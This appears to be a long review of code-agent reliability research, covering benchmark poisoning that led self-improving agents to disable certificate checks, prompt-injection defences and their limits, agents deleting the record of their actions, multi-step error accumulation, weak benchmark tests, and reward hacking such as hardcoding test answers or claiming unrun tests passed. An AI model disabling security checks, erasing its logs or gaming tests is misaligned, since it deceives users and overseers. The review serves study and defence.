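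Within a few rounds, two of the agents, SICA and Hyperagents, gave themselves instructions to switch off the check. Roesner and Kohno then gave them ten ordinary tasks involving sites with valid certificates, three times each, and all 30 solutions from each agent were insecure. Agents that had used a clean version of the benchmark wrote no insecure solutions.

A third agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, was harder to poison because its built-in instructions discourage changes that help only with a particular benchmark. Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite those instructions, which a real attacker couldn't do. Even then, the attack worked with Qwen3.5-397B but not with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it had worked with Sonnet 4.5 in both of the other agents.

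The habit was hard to remove. After more rounds on the clean benchmark, the three agents still each wrote 28 to 30 insecure solutions out of 30. A general security benchmark with an added certificate task helped little more. A benchmark built to undo this habit reduced the number to 8 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and to zero for the other two, but designing it required knowing what the poison was.

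Review by other models wasn't reliable either. SICA's three model-based reviewers let the insecure instructions through because those instructions improved the score. When Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer, it approved the insecure change in the first round and rejected it in the second, after which the solutions were safe.

In these experiments, every task in the benchmark pushed the agent in the same direction. It's unclear whether a few poisoned tasks in a large, otherwise normal benchmark would have the same effect. An attempt to teach the agents a custom back door mostly failed, perhaps because it was less familiar to them than code that switches off a certificate check.

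### Separating instructions from data

The simplest form of separation is to remove text that people can't see. Removing HTML comments stopped all the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay. Doing so would also delete the messages that projects leave there for their own agents, and an attacker could switch to visible text.

Searching for suspicious phrases works less well. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 phrases, and automatic filtering left 123 candidates. Of these, 116 were false alarms, many of them reports or discussions of prompt injection. More elaborate filters can also be fooled. *CodeSentinel* (2026) looks for injections in code, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.82 to 0.74 when an attacker who knew how it worked added decoys.

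Another option is to train the model to ignore injected instructions. *SecPO* (2026) reports that this cut the success rate of adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's defences, roughly tenfold. The average cost of a successful attack on Qwen3.6-27B rose from $5.92 to $34.90. In one successful attack, a project's README presented an unrelated requirement as part of the task.

Training may work better against injected instructions than against XOXO because injected instructions ask for something the user didn't, while a harmful rename has no such sign. But current models aren't immune to injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an automated attacker broke through Gemini Flash 3.6 and its additional defences in 6 of 80 scenarios, using at most 25 queries for each. The scenarios were general agent tasks rather than coding tasks.

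Systems such as CaMeL go further and separate the data an agent reads from the decisions about what it does next. This is difficult for a code agent, which has to choose its next step based on test results and error messages. Fu and colleagues discussed such systems but didn't test whether they stop CARI or how many tasks they would prevent an agent from completing.

### Security instructions

Adding a short reminder to write secure code is cheap but doesn't help much. In the study by Peng and colleagues, it lowered the success of the information-exposure attack from 54.2% to 43.3% with Kimi K2 and from 19.0% to 17.9% with Qwen3-Coder. Fu and colleagues compared a general warning about unsafe tool output with a strict policy that restricted specific kinds of action. They also gave the agents legitimate tasks that required similar actions:

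| Instruction | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Strict policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The strict policy worked against these attacks, but under it GPT-5.4-mini failed about four out of five legitimate tasks. Ordinary coding work would suffer less, since most of it doesn't involve passwords or permissions. The policy listed the kinds of attack in the test, and the attacks weren't changed to get around it.

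*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write a longer policy from examples of known attacks. The policy adds about 2,400 tokens to the system prompt. Across six models, a policy covering all the known threats reduced the share of harmful tasks that agents carried out from 67.4% to 43.6%. A policy written for one type of threat reduced it to 14.5%, but the operator has to know in advance which type to expect.

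Refusals of legitimate work were reportedly rare, at 0.14% of 731 ordinary coding tasks. However, Wu and colleagues measured only whether the model refused in a single reply, not whether an agent could finish the task. With one version of the broad policy, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful tasks, yet 92.5% of its attempts failed. If the policy made the model worse at using its tools, legitimate tasks would also fail without raising the refusal rate.

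Wu and colleagues tested SkillShield on harmful requests but did not separately measure instructions hidden in a repository or use adaptive attackers. Even fixed rewordings that added a role or an imaginary scenario to the requests weakened it, raising the attack success rate against one version of the broad policy from 40.1% to 47.8%.

### Dependency checks, permissions and sandboxes

Checking that a package exists catches an invented name only until someone registers it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 of the 823 packages the models named. Half of the flagged names existed in the Python registry, but their descriptions or other details looked suspicious. Some were probably harmless, since the list includes old or alternative names for well-known projects. A stricter check that blocked all of them would stop some legitimate installations,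 and an attacker could try to pass it by making a malicious package look more established.

A list of approved packages is harder to get around, because an attacker can't get a package onto it just by registering a new name. However, an agent has to ask before it can use any new package, and the list doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over an approved one.

Limiting an agent's permissions helps even when an attack has fooled the model. An agent that only labels issues doesn't need a shell or a token that can change the repository, and without them the attack on Gemini CLI could have stolen little. A sandbox without passwords or open internet access would stop an agent from sending out a private key, however convincing the error message was. An adaptive attacker would have to find a flaw in the restrictions or a harmful action they still allow.

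Tasks that need the blocked access will fail or have to wait for a person's approval. None of the attack studies above measured how many tasks this would affect. Codex and Claude Code deleted the record of their actions in every run. Doing so may require only permission to edit local files, so the scaffold should keep the record where the agent can't change it.

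## How do errors build up when a task is split into steps?

When a code agent splits a large task into smaller ones (decomposition), it can make errors in the plan, the subtasks, the interfaces between them, or the assembly of the pieces into one program. An interface is everything about one piece of code that another relies on to use it, such as a function's name, the order of its arguments and the units of the numbers it returns. One agent may work through the subtasks in turn, or the scaffold may give them to several agents, each with its own context.

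A subtask needs less context than the whole task, and the agent can test it separately. But testing one subtask usually doesn't check its interfaces with the others, which is why Zhang and colleagues list consistency between subtasks among the requirements for a robust code agent.

### Two correct functions in a broken program

Suppose a shop wants coupons that expire. The plan has one subtask for creating coupons and another for rejecting expired ones, and the agent writes these two functions:

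```python
def new_coupon(code, days):
    now = time.time_ns() // 1_000_000
    return {"code": code, "expires": now + days * 86_400_000}

def is_expired(coupon):
    return time.time() > coupon["expires"]
```

`new_coupon` stores the expiry time in milliseconds, the unit that web browsers use, but `is_expired` compares it with a clock that counts seconds. Each function still passes its own test. The first test checks that a seven-day coupon expires 604,800,000 milliseconds from now. The second builds a coupon by hand, sets its expiry to an hour ago in seconds, and checks that `is_expired` rejects it.

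The assembled program compares an expiry time of about 1.8 trillion, in milliseconds, with a clock reading of about 1.8 billion, in seconds, so a seven-day coupon stays valid for about 57,000 years. Each function follows a reasonable reading of the plan, which didn't give a unit. Naming the field `expires_at_seconds` in the plan would probably have prevented the bug. A test that creates a coupon, moves the clock forward eight days and tries to use the coupon would have caught it.

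Agents that send each other messages can fail in a similar way. *MASLab* (2025) analyses errors in AgentVerse, a multi-agent system in which one step must output a list of agents in a fixed format. With the small model Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting errors caused 53% of the failures on a general-knowledge test and 57% on a maths test. Current models probably make fewer such errors.

### The arithmetic of many steps

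Let $H$ be the number of dependent steps in a task (its horizon), and $r$ the probability that the agent gets a step right when all earlier steps were right. If a single error ruins the result, the agent has to get every step right:

$$P(\text{success}) = \underbrace{r \times r \times \dots \times r}_{H} = r^H$$

The interfaces between modules count as steps too. Eight modules that are each right 99% of the time give an overall success rate of 92%. Adding ten interfaces of the same reliability lowers it to 83%.

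Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the horizon at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln r}$$

| Reliability per step | Success after 10 steps | Success after 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

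An improvement from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible in a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer.

Checking each step has a similar effect. Suppose a check catches 90% of errors, never rejects a correct step, and gives the agent one retry that is as reliable as the first attempt. A step then succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the check notices and the retry is right:

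$$r' = 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.99891$$

With retries, the success rate after 100 steps is about 90% instead of 37%. But an agent that misread the requirement may well repeat its mistake when it retries. If only half of the retries succeed, the success rate drops to 58%.

### When errors aren't independent or permanent

The formula treats the steps as independent and equally reliable. In practice, an agent may get many steps wrong in a task it misunderstands and none wrong in another. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average reliability is 99% per step, for which the formula gives a completion rate of 37%, but it would complete about 57% of the tasks.

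Recovery matters even more. A code agent that breaks something at step 20 may see a failing test at step 25 and fix it. Let $e$ be the chance that a step introduces an error into correct work, and $q$ the chance that a step repairs faulty work. If $P_t$ is the probability that the work is correct after $t$ steps, then

$$P_{t+1} = (1-e)\,P_t + q\,(1-P_t)$$

Over a long run, $P_t$ settles at $q/(q+e)$. With $e = 0.01$ and $q = 0.2$, the work is correct 95% of the time, whether the run has 100 steps or 1,000. Without repair, the chance of success falls towards zero. Success over a long run therefore depends mainly on how many errors the agent can detect and undo. The coupon bug would survive any number of steps if no test covered it. An agent can also lose work that was already right, for example by overwriting a correct edit.

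### Models that repeat their mistakes

Repair is less likely if one mistake raises the chance of another. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired each word with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total without reasoning first. Five of the seven models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

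To separate the effect of mistakes from that of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting a step as right if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the record rose. This also happened with much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, although length wasn't the problem for them, since they were nearly perfect after a correct record.

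Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Self-conditioning does not change the formula $r^H$ above, because there the first error has already ruined the run. When recovery is possible, self-conditioning lowers $q$.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Removing the history helped the other models too, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. Today's code agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them. But they can't completely ignore their past answers, because their earlier edits are still in the files.

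Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors at each step were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps. But a model doesn't have to add numbers one after another, and it can go wrong in many more ways when editing a repository.

### Is it the steps or the length of the context?

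Long runs have both more steps and more text. To find out which causes errors, Mittal ran nine models on four kinds of artificial task with 2 to 32 steps. In three, the model kept track of account balances, followed a variable through a series of assignments, or applied a series of edits to a short string. In the fourth, it used a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, where inspecting each link revealed the next.

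Success fell in line with $r^H$ in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, it stayed high up to some length and then dropped suddenly. The chain task had the steepest falls:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
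| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Some of these drops are too steep for a constant $r$. Given Qwen2.5-72B's 87% at eight steps, the formula predicts 76% at 16, but the measured rate is 13%. The percentages are consistent with only about 15 runs each, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Mittal also presented the first three tasks in three ways. In the normal version, the model got one instruction per turn and kept the full history. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the odds of success by 36%. When the model kept only a carried-over state and the most recent turns, the odds fell by 50% per doubling. When it got all the instructions in one message, they fell by 33%, which is not significantly different from the normal version. Because the odds fell faster with a shortened context, Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the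 length of the context.

That conclusion is too broad for code agents. Cutting the history also removed information the model may have needed, so the result doesn't show that length is harmless. The contexts held at most 32 short instructions, so they were probably also far shorter than those in which length alone lowered accuracy. Mittal warns against trimming context, but Yu and colleagues found that masking old output slightly raised the average resolve rate of current code agents, which can reopen a file if they need it again.

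Mittal also calls eventual collapse "a mathematical certainty", which is true only if errors are permanent. Errors were nearly permanent in these tasks, because models rarely recovered from a mistake. However, the tasks were synthetic and the models were mostly old or small, so the percentages in the table are weak evidence about current agents. The projections for well-known benchmarks are even less useful. They use an average reliability of 0.61 per step and give a 42% success rate after eight steps, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%. Averaging over unequal models and tasks could produce such a gap, but the paper doesn't explain it.

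### How current agents do on longer tasks

Horizon can also refer to time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This measure can be used to compare very different tasks, but two tasks that take a person three hours may differ greatly in their number of steps and in how easily an agent can undo a mistake.

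By this kind of measure, agents have improved quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, so a single value of $r$ cannot describe these agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates of 79% for checking training runs and 25% for inference coding, which means writing the software that runs finished models.

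People still do some of the repairs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes such help doesn't measure how long an agent can work reliably by itself.

### What gets lost between planner and coder

Some systems use separate agents for planning and coding. The planner turns the request into a list of steps, and the coder turns the steps into code. Anything the planner leaves out may be missing from the code, even if the original request was clear.

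In *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for rewordings that made three planner-coder systems fail on programming problems they had previously solved. A rewording counted only if all ten attempts failed. The rewordings lowered pass@10, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts, by 7.9% to 83.3% of its original value. The largest relative drop was from an already low 15.2% to 2.4%. Because the researchers looked for failures, these figures are closer to a worst case than to an average.

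Lyu and colleagues then examined 150 of the failures by hand. In 113 of them (75.3%), the plan was logically correct but the coder didn't implement it properly. In 23 the plan was wrong, and in 14 the request was ambiguous.

In one problem, the program had to "remove all duplicates" from a list, meaning to drop every element that occurs more than once. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, the right answer was 1, 3. The planner repeated the phrase without explaining it, and the coder kept one copy of each element, giving 1, 2, 3. In another problem, the plan correctly combined the sum of some numbers with the product of their signs but didn't specify how to handle zeros, so the coder left that case out.

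The 75.3% figure may overstate how much is lost between agents. "Remove all duplicates" is ambiguous in ordinary English, so a single agent could have made the same mistake. The systems also ran on older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and rewording generally affected GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5.

As a remedy, Lyu and colleagues added a monitor agent, which explains the plan's key terms and special cases to the coder and then checks the code against the plan. They also split the system's attempts among three wordings of the request. Together, these changes fixed 40.0% to 88.9% of the failures, depending on the system, model and benchmark. Some of that gain comes from the extra wordings, since pass@10 counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds.

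### When no agent is responsible for the whole

More agents can mean more places for information to get lost. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. In one case of misalignment, an agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to the agent that needed it. Weak verification includes checking only whether the code compiles. Redesigning a system raised its success by 9.4% in one test and 15.6% in another, so weak models weren't the only cause of failure.

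Such lists don't show how much damage each fault does. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and the same lapses may be common in runs that succeed.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared teams with single agents. They asked for a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team version, a manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message each other. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 of them, which already brought the average cost to $1,445. The agents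 had to decide which goal mattered more.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models.

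Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis result mainly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own module and leaves problems with the whole program to others. The Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Across all five models, single agents led by an average of 24 points, which shrank to 4 after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours.

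The adjustment doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the behaviours after being told how each run had ended, which may have biased its judgement, although it had to quote evidence from the record. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Letting all the agents talk in a group chat or review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the complete program, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but on the recommender task Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points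 short.

A similar role might have prevented the coupon bug, since an agent responsible for the whole program would have a reason to test whether a coupon expires and the authority to correct either function. But Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and measured how teams weigh safety against other goals, so it's unclear how many ordinary interface bugs such an agent would catch.

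## How much can compilers, type checkers and tests catch?

Without running the program, a type checker reports code that uses the wrong type of value, such as text where a number is needed. It would probably miss the coupon bug, because seconds and milliseconds are both numbers. If the programmer had defined them as two separate types, the checker would have reported the faulty comparison. Type checkers catch only mistakes that the types can express. Tests can catch many more, but someone has to choose the inputs and know the right answers.

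### Removing invalid code as the model writes it

Each time a model chooses its next token, constrained decoding removes the candidates that can't lead to a valid program. If $s$ is the code so far and $L$ the set of valid programs, a candidate $t$ stays only if some further text $s'$ completes the program:

$$\exists\, s' : \; s\,t\,s' \in L$$

The model then chooses among the remaining candidates. An ordinary compiler can't make this check, because it is built to check complete programs and would reject almost any half-written line.

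Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built such a check for a large part of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. One of their examples stops in the middle of a line:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` takes text, but `num` is a number. These are some possible continuations:

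| Next characters | Valid syntax? | Valid types? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | No | No | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Yes | No | No variable is called `number` |
| `, 10)` | Yes | No | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | Yes | Yes | This turns the number into text |

Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B generated `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. The type-constrained version searched for operations that turn a number into text, found `.toString()` among them, and ruled out `, 10)`. CodeLlama then generated `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

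In the study, 6% of compile errors were syntax errors and the rest were type errors. When six open models wrote programs from descriptions, type constraints cut compile errors by 75% on one set of short problems and 56% on another. Perfect syntax constraints would have cut them by only 9% and 5%.

Correctness improved much less. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. With Qwen2.5 32B, the number of programs that failed to compile fell from 17 to 2 on the first set, but the share of correct programs rose only from 79.6% to 81.8%. Nearly all the remaining failures were programs that compiled but failed their tests.

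In one case, DeepSeek Coder wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor but returned nothing if the loop found none. The constraint forced it to add another statement. It added `return 1`, which was correct, but the type checker would also have accepted `return 0`.

The guarantee also applies only to programs that the model finishes. When the constraint stopped CodeLlama from calling a method that didn't exist, the model chained one valid call after another until it reached its length limit. Checking the types made generation 39% to 52% slower, though Mündler and colleagues hadn't optimised their implementation. The method also needs the model's full list of token probabilities, which providers of closed models don't usually share. Most users of code agents therefore have to compile the code after the agent writes it.

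### Run, read the error, repair

When a program fails to compile or crashes, the agent gets a message that usually names the line and the kind of error. It then edits the code and runs it again. This works well for a misspelt name or a missing argument, since the message gives most of the information needed for the fix. Small models often fail even with this help. On the first set of problems in the same study, Gemma 2 2B fixed only 33.5% of the programs that didn't compile, and 56.4% with type constraints.

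The loop stops helping when another round gives the agent no new information. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, compared several ways of spending extra effort on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B:

| Procedure | Tasks solved | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.8% | 41,332 |
| Repeatedly checking its own patch | 36.8% | 189,371 |
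| Independent retries | 44.2% | 130,564 |
| Eight separate attempts | 46.8% | 275,943 |
| Differential verification | 52.8% | 132,697 |

Asking the agent to check its own patch repeatedly took more than four times as many steps as a single attempt and solved no more tasks. In 78% to 85% of these checks, the agent didn't change the code. Starting over was more useful, because a new attempt might look in a different place.

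Differential verification runs the agent's test on the repository twice, once with the patch and once without it. If the test passes both times, it doesn't detect the bug, so the patch gets no credit for passing it. The search also tries different places and approaches, runs the project's existing tests, and checks that the new test reaches the changed lines, so the improvement in the table comes from all of these steps combined. Stronger models may make better use of self-checks than this one did.

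If an agent fixes only the symptom of a bug, a passing test can lead it to stop too early. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found this in security patches (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*).

### When the code and its tests share a mistake

Suppose a shop's program never checks dates, and the owner asks for coupons that work until 31 March, meaning that customers can still use them on that day. The agent takes "until" to exclude the last day and writes:

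```python
def is_valid(coupon, today):
    return today < coupon["until"]

def test_is_valid():
    coupon = {"until": date(2026, 3, 31)}
    assert is_valid(coupon, date(2026, 3, 30))
    assert not is_valid(coupon, date(2026, 3, 31))
```

The test passes although the function is wrong, and ten more tests based on the same misreading would also pass. Differential verification wouldn't catch the error, because the test fails on the old program, which accepted every coupon, and passes on the new one. If another developer added a correct test for 31 March, the agent might mistake that test for a faulty one and change it to match its own.

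Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, distinguish between hiding a test from the agent and getting the test from an independent source. Hiding a test until the agent has submitted its patch prevents the agent from fitting its code to the test. But if the same model wrote both, the test can share the patch's misreading of the issue. An existing test, a worked example from the user or a question to the user would be more independent.

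Mohsin and colleagues measured how often an agent's own tests accept wrong patches, using a fixed collection of right and wrong patches for 270 tasks. Before further training, only 26.8% of the patches that passed the model's tests were correct. That figure depends on how many wrong patches the collection contains, so it doesn't measure how often patches that pass an agent's tests are wrong in normal use.

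### Changing the code to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Take the correct version of the coupon function, with `today <= coupon["until"]`, and a single test that the coupon works on 24 March. Here are three mutants:

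| Mutant | Result of the test for 24 March | A test that would kill it |
|---|---|---|
| `today >= coupon["until"]` | Killed | 24 March |
| `today < coupon["until"]` | Survives | Valid on 31 March |
| `True` | Survives | Not valid on 1 April |

The mutation score is one out of three, and the two surviving mutants show which tests are missing. Line coverage wouldn't have shown these gaps, since the one test already runs the whole function.

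A high mutation score doesn't show that the code is correct, though. The two assertions for the agent's mistaken version, which uses `<`, would kill all the corresponding mutants, including the correct program, which uses `<=`. Mutation testing checks whether the tests would fail if the code changed, so it can't reveal a misunderstanding behind both the code and the tests.

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) used a simple form of mutation testing on tests written by agents. In each of 90 tasks, an agent had to write tests for part of a real project. The tests had to pass on the working code and fail after the researchers replaced the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. Tests that still pass on the stub have assertions too weak to depend on what the code does. Because the stub removes the behaviour completely, the check is easy to pass, and even the single coupon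 test for 24 March would pass it.

The tests also had to cover a list of cases that experienced engineers had written, and another model judged whether they did. Raghavendra and colleagues compared eight models in mini-SWE-agent, and all of them passed the stub check about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they covered the required cases. The cases that the best models missed were mostly edge cases. GPT-5.4 in Codex had the highest overall score for writing tests, at only 44%.

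Training can improve an agent's tests. For each patch that their model wrote, Mohsin and colleagues generated altered versions and kept those that failed the benchmark's own tests, along with the model's other failed patches for the same task. The model then got a higher reward the more of these wrong versions its test exposed:

$$V = \frac{\text{wrong versions exposed}}{\text{wrong versions tried}} + 0.5\,[\text{all exposed}] - c$$

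The bracket is 1 if the test exposed every wrong version and 0 otherwise. The penalty $c$ is 0.5 if the test accepts the model's own patch when that patch is wrong, 0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's tests determine which versions are wrong, so a test isn't rewarded for rejecting the correct program. If several assertions expose the same version, they share the credit, so repeating an assertion earns nothing extra. A correct patch always earns more than an incorrect one, however good the test is.

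Before this stage, the model had trained on successful examples, and its tests rejected 73.0% of the wrong patches in the collection. Afterwards, its tests rejected 87.4% of them and accepted more of the correct patches. Rewarding the model only for correct patches gave about a third of that gain. Over both stages of training, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. When the agent made eight attempts and used its tests to choose one, the share rose from 33.5% to 50.5%.

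Still, more than half of the patches that passed the trained model's tests were wrong. The method also relies on the benchmark's tests as ground truth, and those tests have faults too.

### How many accepted patches are wrong?

Program repair researchers call patches that pass a benchmark "plausible", because passing a finite set of tests doesn't make them correct. Developers wrote each set of tests in SWE-bench to check one particular fix, not to reject every wrong alternative.

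*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these tests in two stages. First, a model wrote tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. Then it wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. If a test rejected a patch that three models had voted equivalent to the real fix, the method loosened that test.

The 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed stronger tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

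One group of rejected patches shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as wrong. A Django issue called for passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The real fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion but passed the original test, which used only a text password. They crash if the password is a number, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the new test arguably adds a requirement.

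Other audits give different figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches written by SWE-agent with GPT-4, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests, and a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports 26.8% for SWE-bench Verified. In that audit, a model tried to write tests that the real fix passes and the agent's patch fails, and a patch was counted as wrong if there was even one such test.

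The higher figures are partly due to a more thorough search for faults, but they also depend on treating the real fix as the standard. A patch can be acceptable even if it behaves differently from that fix on inputs the issue doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend distinguishing patches that behave differently from patches judged to be wrong, and allowing "uncertain" as a verdict. The audits used different agents and rules, so averaging their results would be meaningless. Even the lowest figure is large compared with the gaps between leading agents.

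Benchmark tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI examined 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 didn't consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One of these tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so correct patches that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't specify. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose tasks that were hard to pass.

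In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to an automated review with a human check, and in 9.4% according to a panel of engineers.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) checks tests suspected of being too strict by relaxing one requirement and regrading old patches. A weaker test lets more patches pass even if the original was fair, so the study also relaxes tests that reviewers had found to be fair, for comparison.

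An agent's score rises when tests accept wrong patches and falls when they reject correct ones. If a fifth of the accepted patches are wrong, an agent with a resolve rate of 80% has solved 64% of the tasks, plus an unknown number for which the tests rejected a correct patch. Weak tests can also hide failures in studies of robustness. If rewording an issue makes an agent write an incomplete fix that still passes the tests, the resolve rate stays the same.

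As of late 2026, a gap of a few points between two strong agents on SWE-bench Verified or the public part of SWE-bench Pro can't settle which is better. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on a cleaner subset. That would make the existing scores easier to interpret but wouldn't repair the tests.

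### Passing the tests without doing the task

The wrong patches above may all be honest mistakes, but an agent can also game the tests by making them pass without doing the work. It can check for the exact inputs the tests use and return the expected answers, delete the check that reports an error, or claim that tests passed when it never ran them. Researchers call the general problem reward hacking, because training rewards the agent for passing tests rather than for the behaviour the tests are supposed to represent.

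*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests for individual features, such as joining two tables in a database. Hidden tests combined the same features, for example in a query that joins tables and then groups the result. The benchmark measured reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

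Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. The gap ranged up to 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and up to 100 points on those with more than 25,000. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test programs in a table and returned stored answers. Further rounds of improvement didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it, because the agents were still trying to pass the visible tests.

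However, the gap overstates deliberate gaming because it also includes ordinary interface bugs, like the one with the coupons, where two features work alone but fail together. Zhao and colleagues count these bugs as reward hacking too. They found larger gaps in weaker models, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as cheating.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) separates cheating from honest solving by using tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any pass is a sign of cheating. Stronger models generally cheated more. They are better at building working systems, and also better at getting around tests they can't pass honestly.

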